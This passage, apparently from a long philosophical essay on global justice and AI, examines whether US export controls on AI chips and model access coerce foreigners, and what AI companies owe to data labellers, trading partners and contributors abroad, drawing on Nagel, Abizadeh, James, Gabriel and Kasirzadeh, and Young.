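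Andrea Sangiovanni argues that duties of justice do not depend on coercion. In "Global Justice, Reciprocity, and the State" (2007), he imagines that an attack destroys a state's means of enforcing its laws, but its people keep paying taxes and obeying the law. He thinks they would still owe one another justice.

In Sangiovanni's view, duties of equality depend on what citizens and residents do for one another. People need physical security, stable property and a working legal system to pursue almost any plan of life. A state can supply these goods only because its citizens and residents pay for them, comply with its laws and take part in its institutions. Everyone who gets rich in the society does so with this help, and so owes a fair return to those who gave it. Foreigners generally haven't given it, so they have no claim to equality. Sangiovanni thinks they can still have claims of justice,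 but that looser cooperation between countries calls for less demanding principles, which depend on what the participants provide for each other.

In later work he asked why coercion should call for equality in particular. *A Brief for Pluralism* discusses his example of a person who breaks into a cabin to escape a deadly storm. Because the break-in is justified, she owes the owner for the damage but nothing for the intrusion. So if a state has good reason to coerce its people, it is unclear why it should also owe them equal shares.

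*A Brief for Pluralism* argues that coercion can create duties that fall short of requiring equality. A ruler's coercion is legitimate only if the people under it can at least object to it. To do that they must be able to reason and plan, which requires food, shelter, education and health care. The ruler must therefore provide these things if nobody else does. This demand is plausible for a government that controls most of its subjects' lives, but it seems disproportionate for one that forbids foreigners a single product. The duty therefore presumably grows with how much of people's lives the coercion covers.

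These theories give foreigners living abroad weaker claims of justice than foreigners living in the country. The June 2026 order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from its two models, and some of them lived in the United States, paid its taxes and obeyed its laws. On Blake's and Sangiovanni's views, and probably on Nagel's, the government owed those who lived there a justification as equals, regardless of what it owed the clinic.

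### Conditions of justice and means to it

Abizadeh distinguishes three meanings of the claim that justice "requires" a state or something like one. Such an institution could be necessary before any demand of justice arises (an existence condition), part of what justice consists in (a constitutive condition), or a means of achieving justice (an instrumental condition).

Parenthood is a simple parallel. A person has parental duties only if they have a child, so having a child is an existence condition of those duties. Keeping the child well fed is part of fulfilling them, and money is a means to it. A parent with no money still has a duty to feed the child, and has a reason to get some money.

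Abizadeh argues that Rawls's own case for focusing on institutions treats them as a means to justice. Many separate deals, each fair, can slowly produce a society in which some people have no real chance to deal fairly. No individual can foresee or prevent this, so institutions have to correct for it. If that is why justice needs institutions, people who trade across borders without them have a reason to build them. Partial improvements are still worth making if fully just institutions can't be achieved.

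This damages one of Nagel's supporting arguments. Following Thomas Hobbes, he argues that people can't act justly on a large scale unless they can count on others to do the same, and that only a sovereign with a monopoly of force can give them that assurance. The sovereign is then a means to justice, so the lack of one between countries doesn't prove that people in different countries owe each other nothing. To limit the scope of justice, Nagel needs his other claim, that a demand for equality arises only when people are coerced in their own name.

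Abizadeh similarly objects that Sangiovanni and Barry treat the joint provision of public goods as a precondition of justice, when it may be one of the things justice demands. This objection is less convincing, because a duty to return what others have given can arise only after they have given it. Sangiovanni can also accept that countries sometimes have reason to start new joint projects while denying that they already owe each other the proceeds.

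No international body governs the world's supply of AI chips. Unless duties of justice require such a body in order to exist, its absence doesn't show that people abroad have no claim of justice to the chips. If the body is instead a means of fulfilling those duties, its absence might itself be an injustice.

### Rulers who claim no authority

Nagel's remaining claim is that only coercion in people's own name has to meet the demands of equality. This would let a tyrant escape those demands by dropping the pretence of ruling for anyone but himself. Abizadeh calls this perverse, and A. J. Julius pressed a similar objection in "Nagel's Atlas". According to a blog post about the article, also titled *Nagel's Atlas* (Harry 2005), Julius shares Nagel's basic assumptions but concludes that justice is global in scope.

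Nagel saw part of the problem. In a footnote answering a question from the legal scholar Robert Post, he says that the subjects of a colonial or occupying power have claims of justice against it. Such a power claims political authority and doesn't purport to rule by force alone. It expects its subjects to uphold its laws as participants and presents those laws as serving their interests, even though they had no part in making them. It therefore rules in their name in a broad sense.

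Abizadeh replies that however broadly Nagel reads the phrase, it must exclude some cases of naked force, or it adds nothing to the requirement of coercion. The excluded cases will include the worst rulers. Defenders of Nagel can answer that hardly any real state coerces its subjects without also claiming that they have a duty to obey, so tyrants who make no such claim are mostly hypothetical.

They can also say that a tyrant who enslaves people violates rights they have against everyone, and that it would be odd to complain that he also distributed income unfairly. This is a good answer for slavery, but a weaker one for a ruler who respects basic rights, claims no authority over the people he coerces and still controls something they badly need. It is hard to imagine a ruler in this position toward people in his own country, but it is fairly common toward people in other countries.

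### Duties between equality and humanity

Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel, in "Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?" (2006), reject the view that people in different countries must owe each other either full equality or only humanitarian concern. Their main example is the WTO. A government can't choose which WTO rules to follow, and although it can in theory leave, its country would then lose access to world markets. "Opting out is not a real option", they write in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. They conclude that the WTO makes rules for individuals directly, whatever its treaties say about states.

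Bodies with this kind of power do not have to equalise incomes, but they owe the people under their rules more than rescue from starvation. Cohen and Sabel describe a standard of inclusion, under which those who make the rules should take everyone's interests into account, give reasons that the people affected could be expected to weigh, and let them be heard.

Nagel objects that cooperation alone doesn't create intermediate duties, and that nobody has explained what does. Cohen and Sabel, however, also point to rules that people can't realistically refuse. Nagel's objection would be stronger if intermediate duties were a diluted form of equality, such as half of the difference principle. But a right to hear reasons is separate from a right to equal shares, and someone can have the first in full without the second.

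### How chip controls reach third countries

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 because it feared China's military use of AI. According to *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), a Völkerrechtsblog article by the law student Shivam Kumar, the controls reach far beyond American exporters because nearly every advanced chip depends at some stage on American technology. Even ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips, uses American components.

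The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to chips made abroad. The US government can forbid a Taiwanese manufacturer from selling a chip to a third country even if no American company takes part in the sale. A manufacturer that disobeys risks being put on the Entity List, which cuts it off from American business. Manufacturers comply because few technology companies could survive that.

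In January 2025 the Biden administration went further with the AI diffusion rule, which sorted all countries into three tiers. The United States and eighteen close allies could get the chips without a licence. Twenty-three countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could expect a refusal. All other countries, including most poor ones, could each receive the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips from 2025 to 2027 before more licence requirements applied. A government could double its country's cap by agreeing to align its export controls with American security standards.

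The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply with most of it, so the tiers never really operated. Völkerrechtsblog nevertheless finds that their aims continued to shape licensing decisions. In January 2026 the government began to review sales of some powerful chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal. Sellers must accept volume caps and independent testing, among other conditions. Within a week, a House of Representatives committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would ban sales of the next generation of chips to China for two years. The November 2026 rule on remote use then extended controls from owning chips to renting them. By late 2026, third countries faced no general cap, but they were subject to controls that Washington had repeatedly rewritten without their involvement.

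China's commerce ministry has also proposed export controls. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology that open-source releases have already made public. Meanwhile, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

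The Chinese draft thus does not restrict API access, which the American order of June 2026 cut off. But a country that bought Chinese clusters to avoid American licensing might find that China requires a license too.

### Whether refusing to sell is coercion

A baker who refuses to sell someone bread hasn't coerced her, since he has left her as hungry as she was before. If he threatens to ruin every other baker in town who sells to her, he has done something quite different, even if he has never spoken to her.

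A frontier lab that decides not to serve a country resembles the baker who keeps his bread. When the United States forbids a Taiwanese manufacturer to supply a third country, it resembles the baker who threatens his rivals, because it clearly coerces the manufacturer and so takes an option away from the buyer. An export ban on American companies is harder to classify. If a country is like a single trader, it is only keeping its own goods, but if the traders are the lab and the clinic, the government is stopping a willing seller from supplying a willing buyer.

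Himmelreich's coercion argument draws on the political theorist Laura Valentini, whose 2011 account of coercion favours the clinic. She defines coercion by its effect on freedom, whereas many philosophers define it by commands and threats. In interactional coercion, one agent foreseeably and avoidably places non-trivial constraints on another's freedom, compared with the freedom the other would have had without the intervention. In systemic coercion, a system of rules does the same to the people who live with it, even if nobody in particular intends this. In her view, interactional coercion between states calls for principles about when they may interfere with one another, while systemic coercion calls for principles of socio-economic justice. She presents this as a third way between confining such justice to states and extending domestic principles to the whole world.

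On this account, the order that takes away the clinic's triage model coerces the clinic, which would have kept the model if the government had done nothing. A lab's original decision not to offer a model does not coerce the clinic, because the model would not exist without the lab. The word "non-trivial" also distinguishes losing Fable 5 in June, which was a small constraint for most people, from a cap that stops a country from building a data centre, which would be a large one.

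But the result depends oddly on who owns the lab. If the US government owned Anthropic, its refusal to serve foreigners would be a seller's refusal and would coerce nobody, yet the clinic would lose just as much. Valentini could reply that the whole system of patents, contracts and export controls coerces the clinic whoever owns the lab. But without that system there might be no advanced chips either, so it is hard to say how free the clinic would be. And if every serious constraint counts as coercion, her view comes close to what Abizadeh calls the pervasive impact theory, on which claims of justice arise wherever institutions deeply affect people's prospects. That may be a good theory, but it depends little on the special wrongness of forcing people.

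David Miller, a British political theorist, defines coercion more narrowly. In his view, to coerce someone is to force her to do a particular thing, while to prevent her is to block one option and leave her the rest. Abizadeh had claimed that foreigners subject to a state's border controls have a right to take part in deciding them, and Miller objected that these controls generally prevent and do not coerce. Abizadeh defends his claim in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010). Most chip controls are prevention in Miller's sense, since a clinic without American chips can still do anything that doesn't require them.

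The offer to double a country's cap differs because it pressed governments to do one specific thing, which was to copy American export policy. American officials could call it an incentive, but the United States had itself set the limit it offered to relax. If other countries had no claim to buy the chips, the offer gave them something extra, but if they had such a claim, it put a condition on something they were already entitled to. So the argument from coercion sometimes depends on first settling what people are entitled to.

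The controls on third-party sales don't have this problem, since a Taiwanese company surely doesn't need American permission to own what it makes. These controls are coercive on any reasonable account, even if excellent security reasons justify them. An ordinary ban on American exports is a borderline case. Not much should depend on whether it counts as coercion, and a theory that makes everything depend on this is probably focused on the wrong question.

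### Whether terms of service can coerce

An AI company has no police to enforce its contract with a clinic. If the clinic breaks the contract, the company can sue or stop the service. When the clinic signed, the contract only added to its options. Nagel would call this arrangement voluntary, since he says the same of international bodies that states have strong incentives to join and would lose a lot by leaving.

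Suppose that two years later the company says it will end the service within a week unless the clinic hands over its patients' records. The contract allows the company to leave at will, and perhaps it need not give a reason. But the clinic has not replaced its triage nurse, so losing the service would now leave it worse off than if it had never signed. The company is threatening a loss that it helped make possible.

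So people are rarely coerced into accepting terms of service unless every alternative is intolerable, but the terms can leave a company free to coerce them later. (A company that could make this threat and never does raises a separate worry about domination.) If the company does make the threat, the clinic could demand that it withdraw it, but Blake's argument wouldn't support a demand for an equal share of the company's profits. His argument concerns a state that writes the property and tax laws for a whole society, and a company that writes one contract, however one-sided, does much less.

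### What a defender of Nagel must say

The chip controls bind people who have no vote on them. The most obvious defence of Nagel treats the controls like immigration rules, which he discusses. Immigration rules greatly affect foreigners, but a state only enforces the rules against them and doesn't ask them to accept the rules as their own. It therefore doesn't have to justify the rules to them as equals, provided that it respects their basic rights. The same reasoning applies to the clinic's patients, since the US government doesn't ask them to accept the chip controls as their own.

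The Taiwanese manufacturer fits it less well. It has to find out who its customers are, apply for licences and turn down sales that its own government might allow. The United States claims jurisdiction over it and expects it to treat American law as binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the usual contrast with a Canadian, who cannot vote in American elections but whose economic life Canadian law governs. The foreign direct product rule blurs that contrast because it puts part of the manufacturer's business under American law without giving its owners and workers a vote.

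The manufacturer's case meets half of the test in Nagel's footnote on colonial rule, because the United States expects the manufacturer to cooperate. But American officials don't present the controls as serving Taiwan's interests, let alone those of the buyers who go without. The United States also regulates only one kind of transaction and doesn't provide Taiwan with a legal system. A defender of Nagel can therefore consistently say that the United States doesn't rule in the manufacturer's name and that the controls create no duty of equality.

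On this defence, the United States would owe foreigners more if it claimed to regulate chips for everyone's benefit than if it openly regulated them for its own, which is the perverse result that Abizadeh describes. The answer that worked in the slaveholder case helps little here, because a chip control usually violates no basic right and starves nobody. The defender would have to say that a government may bind foreigners to rules about something they badly need, and give them no reasons, hearing or appeal, as long as it doesn't violate basic rights or cause a disaster that it has a duty to relieve.

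That is hard to believe, and a defender of Nagel has no strong need to believe it. They would do better to accept intermediate duties of the kind that Cohen and Sabel describe and insist that equality is owed only within states. This gives up Nagel's claim that there are no duties between humanitarian ones and those of full justice, but it keeps his explanation of why fellow citizens owe each other more. Kumar's demands in Völkerrechtsblog are about as demanding as these intermediate duties. He asks for public criteria for deciding who gets access, a role for the affected states in setting them, and a review procedure. He concedes that such criteria would still sort countries into groups and that technologically powerful states would have the most influence over them.

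These duties would entitle the clinic's government to a justification for the restriction and somewhere to contest it, but they would not get the clinic a chip or a share of anyone's profits. They would reach the unconnected clinic up the road only through its government, because they arise from making rules that others can't refuse.

States usually acquired power first and had to justify it later, when the people under them began to demand it. Nagel thought global justice, if it came at all, would probably come the same way. Powerful states would create plainly unjust global institutions, and other people would then press to reform them. The chip controls may be an early example, although the United States so far claims only the right to make foreigners comply, not the right to govern them.

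## What is owed to trading partners and contributors abroad

The chip controls affect people abroad as customers, but many of those people are also suppliers. Kenyans label the data that models learn from, Taiwanese factories make the chips, and anyone who has published a paper or posted a photograph may have added a little to a model's training. People can contribute without using the models. If contributing creates duties, AI companies may owe them even to people who don't depend on any model and aren't affected by American export rules.

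Suppose the company trained its triage model partly on patient records that the clinic handed over in return for three free months of service. The company also used records from the second clinic up the road, whose paper files an aid project had scanned years before. The second clinic got nothing for its records and still has no internet connection, so it can't use the model it helped to make.

### James on dividing the gains from trade

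In *Fairness in Practice* (2012), Aaron James, the source of Himmelreich's level playing field argument, describes international trade as a social practice. Countries rely on one another's markets over long periods, under institutions they have created, in order to raise their national incomes. The Beaker Folk had no such institutions, so Brian Barry's point about prehistoric pottery does little damage here. James thinks that the participants in such a practice must divide its gains fairly, even if no world state exists and even if justice does not require equal incomes for all human beings. He defends three principles:

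- Due care: trade must leave nobody worse off than they would have been if their society had been closed to it. Governments can ensure this with social insurance, compensation or temporary trade barriers.
- International relative gains: trading countries should share the gains from trade equally, although special claims, such as severe need, can justify giving some countries more.
- Domestic relative gains: each country should divide its share equally among its citizens unless it has a special justification for doing otherwise.

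The gains include only what trade adds. Suppose two countries of equal size would have incomes of $80 and $20 per person without trade, and trade raises these to $110 and $30. The rich country gains $30 per person and the poor one $10. If the gains were equal, each would gain $20, for incomes of $100 and $40. The gap would then be $60, the same as without trade. Dividing the gains equally therefore stops trade from widening the gap, but only the exception for need can narrow it.

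Critics have focused on the comparison with a world without trade. Risse and Wollner (2013), in *Critical Fairness in Practice*, doubt that it can serve as the benchmark for dividing the gains. Barry (2014), in *The regulation of harm in international trade*, objects to its use in the due care principle. James asks how a person's life would have gone if their society had closed itself to trade, perhaps gradually, around the time of their birth. Barry says he knows of no social scientist who thinks anyone can work this out.

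He also thinks it is the wrong question. He imagines a Mexican corn farmer who lived decently while Mexico was partly open to trade and struggles now that a free trade agreement has opened it further. The farmer would have been even poorer if Mexico had been closed to trade, so the due care principle gives him no complaint, although he seems to be the sort of person it should protect. The same would be true of a call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to a foreign chatbot, since she would never have had the job without trade. The principle also does little for the first clinic if the company cuts it off, because a closed country would have no foreign triage model to lose.

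### Chips and patents under James's principles

James's second principle is more relevant to AI. He applies his principles to the structure of trade over time, not to single deals. A government that won't sell chips to a country could argue that without a sale there are no gains to divide, but the country may still be selling minerals and labelled data to American companies and buying finished services from them. The question is whether this whole pattern of trade gives it a fair share of the gains.

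In *Fortune and Fairness in Global Economic Life* (2017), James argues that present trade rules hold countries to whatever they already do best. For poorly endowed countries, this can mean continued low incomes from farming and raw materials, even though several countries have recently succeeded through policies that changed what they were good at. A lasting version of the withdrawn caps on chips could have a similar effect. A country allowed to export labelled data but not to build large data centres would find it hard to move beyond low-paid work in the AI industry.

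Security complicates the argument because James's principles concern economic benefits, and he accepts that other values can bear on whether trade is justified. A control that really keeps chips from a hostile army could therefore be right even if it slows a poor country's growth, while one that merely protects an American commercial lead could not be justified this way. A deeper difficulty is that the people who run a practice often disagree about its purpose, as a reviewer of *Fairness in Practice* points out in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. James thinks trade exists to raise national incomes, but the officials who wrote the chip controls plainly had another purpose. If fairness depends on what the participants are trying to achieve together, it is unclear what fairness requires when they disagree about that purpose.

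James himself applies the second principle to intellectual property. The WTO's TRIPS agreement obliges member countries to protect patents and copyrights. He thinks the best defence of TRIPS is that firms shouldn't gain an advantage by using ideas that their competitors paid to develop. But he replies that competition is fair only if each country gets its fair share of the gains, and developing countries would come closer to that share if they could use patented ideas freely. He therefore wants TRIPS to be radically revised.

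AI companies want protection for their own methods, yet they have trained their models on vast amounts of other people's text and images, much of it without payment. A lab that thinks it unfair for a company in Nairobi to copy its patented technique has to explain why its own use of a Kenyan novelist's books was fair. It could say that the novelist can still sell her books, whereas a company that copies the technique takes the lab's customers. That difference is real, but it shrinks as models get better at writing novels that compete with hers.

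### What people abroad supply

Among contributors, data workers have the clearest grievance. They label images, transcribe speech, classify violent or hateful material and check models' output. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) gives the example of autopsy reports, which a model can learn to write only after people sort and annotate its training material. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), data workers supply most of the labour that goes into AI. Some have jobs at outsourcing firms, but most pick up small tasks on platforms such as Appen and Clickworker, where they count as independent providers.

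Reported pay is low. A Time magazine investigation found that Kenyan workers earned less than two dollars an hour for reviewing disturbing material to help train ChatGPT. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid* (2025) cites that investigation and adds a survey of 81 African data workers, who reported short contracts, routine overwork and wages below their national averages. Conditions were similar across companies and countries. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) includes a survey in which 27 data workers, about a fifth of respondents, earned less than $100 a month before tax.

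These surveys are small. An NGO and a workers' union helped with the first, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer, and some of the lowest earners in the second may work only a few hours a week. But workers have also complained outside the surveys. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenyan workers have formed a Data Labelers Association to fight for better conditions. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former outsourcing workers in Kenya are seeking accountability for what they call exploitative conditions.

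Poorer countries also supply many of the minerals in AI hardware. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, Sahebi and Formosa (2025) place this in a longer history of extraction. They cite an estimate by Jason Hickel and colleagues that low- and middle-income countries lost $242 trillion between 1990 and 2015, about thirty times what they received in aid, because richer countries appropriated their resources and labour. That figure covers the whole world economy, of which AI was then a very small part. It also values poor countries' labour and materials at rich countries' prices, so only people who already think the prices paid were unfair will find it persuasive.

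Contributing a lot to an AI model doesn't by itself give anyone a grievance about money. Taiwanese chipmakers and the Dutch company ASML contribute far more to any model than a single labeller does, but they are rich, hard to replace and able to bargain for themselves. They may object to American jurisdiction over their sales, but hardly to their pay.

Writers, photographers and scientists are a different case because many of them published for their own reasons, and their work turned out to be useful for training or designing models. Any payment they received had nothing to do with AI.

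### The tree of knowledge

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (July 2026), the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies such as AI. Four of their arguments appeal to human rights, beneficence, luck of birth and global economic institutions, and a fifth rests on contribution. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh compare human knowledge to a tree that grew over thousands of years and that no person, firm or country could have grown alone. Modern AI, for example, relies on the binary logic of Leibniz and Boole.

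The argument has two versions. In the first, science is a practice that generations have kept going for the common good, and one of its norms is that those who draw on the stock of knowledge should add to it. At a minimum, this means sharing discoveries. If a discovery is too dangerous to share, a developer can give people the benefit in another form, such as a useful tool. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think developers should often do more and reinvest their returns in the health and education of the people who will carry on the practice.

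The second version concerns people who contribute now. Building a frontier model requires educated workers, laboratories, power grids, public data and a functioning world economy. Miners, teachers and transport workers help supply these things. Fair reciprocity requires that everyone who contributes to an effort gets something back, and that those who contribute a lot get more than a little.

This argument seems to leave out subsistence farmers, small children and the inhabitants of remote islands. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody could trace who contributed what, so spreading the benefits to everyone is the best practical way of compensating all the real contributors. Friends who can't remember who ordered which dish do something similar when they split the bill evenly, but they split it only among those who ate together. Likewise, the difficulty of working out each contributor's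 share is not a reason to include people who contributed nothing. To include everyone, the argument needs either the claim that nearly everyone contributed or a different premise, such as one the two philosophers mention, that humanity owns the earth's natural resources in common.

Their paper begins with the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and babies died in births that the forceps might have made safe. The secrecy was appalling mainly because of those deaths, which suggests a duty of humanity more than a debt to earlier surgeons. If the family had hidden an equally ingenious way of curling wigs, it would have owed just as much to other people's knowledge, but few of us would say that it had wronged the world.

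### Unrequested benefits

The tree of knowledge argument relies on a principle of fair play that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated in 1955. Under this principle, when people restrict their own freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, those who benefit owe them similar restraint. Someone who enjoys clean streets because her neighbours take their litter home should take hers home too.

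The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* describes an example from Robert Nozick's well-known reply. Some neighbours set up a public entertainment system and assign every adult a day to run the broadcast. One resident has sometimes enjoyed the programmes but never agreed to take part. Nozick thinks she has no obligation to give up her day, because otherwise people could put others in their debt just by giving them benefits. A lab could likewise say that it never asked Boole to develop his logic or asked anyone to post text on the internet.

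Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that labs actively take these benefits, collecting public knowledge on an industrial scale and making money from it. The philosopher A. John Simmons had drawn a similar distinction between receiving a benefit and accepting it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* illustrates it with a man who refuses to help with a public well but then goes out of his way to fetch water from it. He has accepted the benefit, whereas the resident can't easily avoid hearing the broadcasts. For Simmons, people must also think the benefit is worth the burdens that come with it and know that a cooperative scheme provides it. AI researchers can hardly deny knowing this, since their papers cite the work they rely on.

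The answer defeats Nozick's objection. (His objection was also mainly about what others may force a person to do, so a lab might have a duty of fairness that nobody may enforce.) But the answer doesn't settle to whom the lab would owe a duty of fairness. Hart's principle protects people who accepted some restraint for a joint enterprise. Scientists who publish results they could have kept secret and volunteers who follow an online encyclopedia's rules fit this description. Someone who posted a picture of his dog does not, because he gave up nothing for any enterprise, even if a model learned from the picture.

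The principle does not settle what the lab must give back either. The natural return for restraint is similar restraint, so a lab that reads everyone's research should publish its own when it safely can. Paying money to all of humanity is a further step. Active use is also extremely common. A baker, for example, makes a living using arithmetic and chemistry that he did not discover. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh confine their conclusion to transformative technologies, but the point about active use applies to the baker too. They could reply that his debt is small because his profits are small, and that he pays it through his taxes.

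### Whether wages and taxes settle the debt

If the baker's taxes are enough to repay contributors, perhaps the lab's are too. Labs pay salaries, buy chips and electricity, and pay taxes that support schools and universities. Their customers presumably value the models at more than what they pay. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that technology companies already give back in these ways but doubt that this repays all contributors fairly.

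A lab's taxes are less likely to repay contributors abroad than those at home. An American lab's taxes go mostly to American governments, which can spend them on the universities that trained its engineers. If the lab also drew on research that German or Kenyan taxpayers funded, those taxes don't repay them. But German and Kenyan researchers also read American papers, often for free, and poor countries may well use more shared research than they have so far been able to contribute. If so, an argument from reciprocity implies that rich countries owe the most to other rich countries, which is not what people who worry about global inequality usually hope to show.

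The two clinics raise a different problem, because the difference each contributor makes to the model is a bad measure of what the company owes. Suppose the company used ten million records, and the model would be just as good without the twenty thousand from these clinics. By that measure, the company owes the clinics nothing. The same is true of every other small group of records, so the company could acquire something valuable from five hundred pairs of clinics and pay none of them, even though there would be no model without their records.

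The first clinic got three months' free service, and the labeller got two dollars an hour. Whether that was enough depends on whether each exchange was fair. The second clinic never made an exchange, so the company can't appeal to an agreement with it. The patients in both towns probably never knew that anyone had used their records. If the company still owes anyone something, the clearest case is the second clinic, which can't use the model.

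### How an exchange can be exploitative when both sides gain

Many data workers choose the work because their other options are worse. Companies can still wrong them, because a person can gain from a deal but gain less than she should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains this by comparing the deal with a fair one rather than with no deal.

In its example, an hour of a worker's labour is worth $10 to her employer, and she needs little more than $2 to survive. Any wage between those amounts leaves both better off. If she has no other options, the employer can pay $3, which gives the employer $7 of the $8 benefit and the worker $1. If she is labelling images for an AI company, she is better off than she would be without the job, but the company has used her lack of alternatives to keep nearly all the gain.

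It is tempting to conclude that a fair exchange splits the gain equally, but this can't be right in general. Somebody who charges a lost hiker $1,000 for a bottle of water in the desert is exploiting him. Yet the hiker, who values his life at perhaps a million dollars, gets 99.9 per cent of the benefit. Philosophers have therefore proposed other standards, and they give different verdicts on data work:

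- Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder think that a fair exchange must help to meet the other party's basic needs. A full-time job that pays too little to live on fails this test, whatever the local labour market is like.
- Alan Wertheimer compares the price with what a competitive market would produce if neither side were under undue pressure or lacked information. In a city with many educated people out of work, two dollars an hour might pass. Hiring people to read descriptions of violence without telling them so beforehand would not.
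- Hillel Steiner asks whether a past injustice made the low wage possible. The answer may depend more on the history of Kenya than on anything that an AI company did.

James thinks low pay may stop being exploitative if the world economy as a whole is fair and brings development over time. The reviewer of *Fairness in Practice* gives a good counterexample. If companies in a fair world economy raised sweatshop wages and made the factories safe, that would surely be a moral improvement, and the natural explanation is that the workers would be less exploited.

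A harder objection is that a company that hires Kenyans at two dollars an hour does help them. Companies that hire nobody in Kenya do nothing for Kenyan workers, and most people think they do no wrong, so how can the company that hires Kenyans be acting worse? *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* rejects the principle behind this objection, that a consensual and mutually beneficial exchange can't be morally worse than no exchange. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* comes closer to accepting the objection. It argues that the weaker party's consent is valid in many textbook cases of exploitation, and that if valid consent makes an exchange permissible, those cases aren't wrong.

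The objection leaves out the duties people take on by starting something they were free not to start. Nobody has to give a dinner party, but a host who invites someone and serves her the scraps treats her badly, even if she would have gone hungry at home. Likewise, the company may be free to hire nobody, yet owe decent pay to those it hires. Labellers have a claim to better terms, but a boycott could be worse for them than the exploitation it protests against.

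### Young on responsibility for a supply chain

The labeller's immediate employer may say it can't afford better terms. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes how AI companies outsource data work through chains of contractors. The companies benefit from the work but avoid responsibility for supervising the workers or setting their wages. Each contractor can blame the one above it, and the companies at the top can say they don't employ the workers.

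The American political theorist Iris Marion Young found the same thing in the clothing industry. One supply chain she describes in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) ran from the department store J. C. Penney through an American importer, a Philippine exporter and a Philippine contractor to small factories, and from there to women sewing at home. The factory owners were often close to bankruptcy. Young calls the result a structural injustice, in which many people pursuing their own goals within accepted rules together expose large groups to domination or deprivation.

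She distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. Under the first, liability, people are to blame for a harm if they caused it knowingly and voluntarily. This suits the case of a manager who beats workers or withholds their pay. But liability treats harm as a departure from a normal and acceptable state of affairs, whereas in a structural injustice the normal state of affairs is the problem. Under the second, her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it, whether or not they are to blame. This responsibility is mainly forward-looking, and people can meet it only by acting together.

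On Young's model, the lab is still responsible when it hires through a chain of contractors, and its customers share that responsibility even if the lab is to blame. Young also includes the workers themselves, because they have the strongest interest in change and know the most about conditions. She separates responsibility from blame, so including the workers doesn't mean blaming the victims. The Data Labelers Association is close to what she had in mind, and she would add that others should support it.

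If a lab, four contractors, a government and a hundred million users are all responsible for a labeller's pay, each can reasonably wait for the others, and it can easily happen that nobody acts. Young's answer, as Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli summarise it in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, is to ask more of some people than of others, depending on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to organise with others to do so. A lab has the most power and probably benefits the most. An ordinary user gains something from cheap labelling but has almost no power alone.

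Barry and Ferracioli object that if responsibility is only forward-looking, a company that ignores its workers for twenty years owes no more at the end than it did at the start, so it has little reason to start helping them. They also think Young gives up on liability too early. If two people each light a fire, and the fires merge and destroy a house, both people are liable, even if either fire alone would have destroyed it. Many people can therefore be liable for the same harm.

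For data work, they seem right about the companies at the top. J. C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, while only a handful of labs buy much of the data work for frontier models. A lab can find out what its contractors pay and write a minimum wage into the contract. If it chooses not to, it is liable in the ordinary sense, and talk of shared responsibility may only make its position more comfortable. The social connection model is more useful for people further away, who have done nothing blameworthy and could do little alone.

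The doctor at the first clinic has a complaint against the company about her patients' records, but every morning she also relies on the work of labellers whom the company's contractors may have underpaid. Young would ask her to speak up for the labellers when she can, for instance when clinics like hers negotiate with the company together. Young would not blame her or ask her to give up the triage model.

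## The view that shared infrastructure produces dependence and inequality

Many critics of shared AI infrastructure think it gives a few countries and companies power over everyone else, and that fairer contracts would leave this power in place. Unlike labellers who organise for better pay or clinics that negotiate together, these critics don't accept that the relationship with the company will continue.

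### Dependency theory

The oldest part of their case comes from Latin America. Around 1950 the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch argued that countries which export raw materials and import manufactured goods tend to fall behind, because raw materials get cheaper over time relative to manufactures. A country then has to export more coffee each year to buy the same tractor. In the 1960s Andre Gunder Frank went further, arguing that rich countries had made the others poor, and that poor countries would develop only by loosening their ties to the rich. Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a sociologist who later became president of Brazil, and Enzo Faletto thought that dependent countries could grow, sometimes quickly, but that foreigners would largely decide the kind of growth, with help from a local elite that benefited from it.

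In the AI version, poor countries export minerals and labelled data and import finished services. Prebisch's mechanism fits this badly because the price of any given level of AI performance has fallen steeply. Frank's claim fits worse because South Korea and Taiwan grew rich by selling to the countries he distrusted. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, now makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Neither objection applies to Cardoso and Faletto's version, because a country can gain from AI every year and still have no say in which AI it gets. Their version also suggests that the ministries and telecoms companies that do business with the foreign supplier will defend the arrangement at home.

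### Control of network hubs

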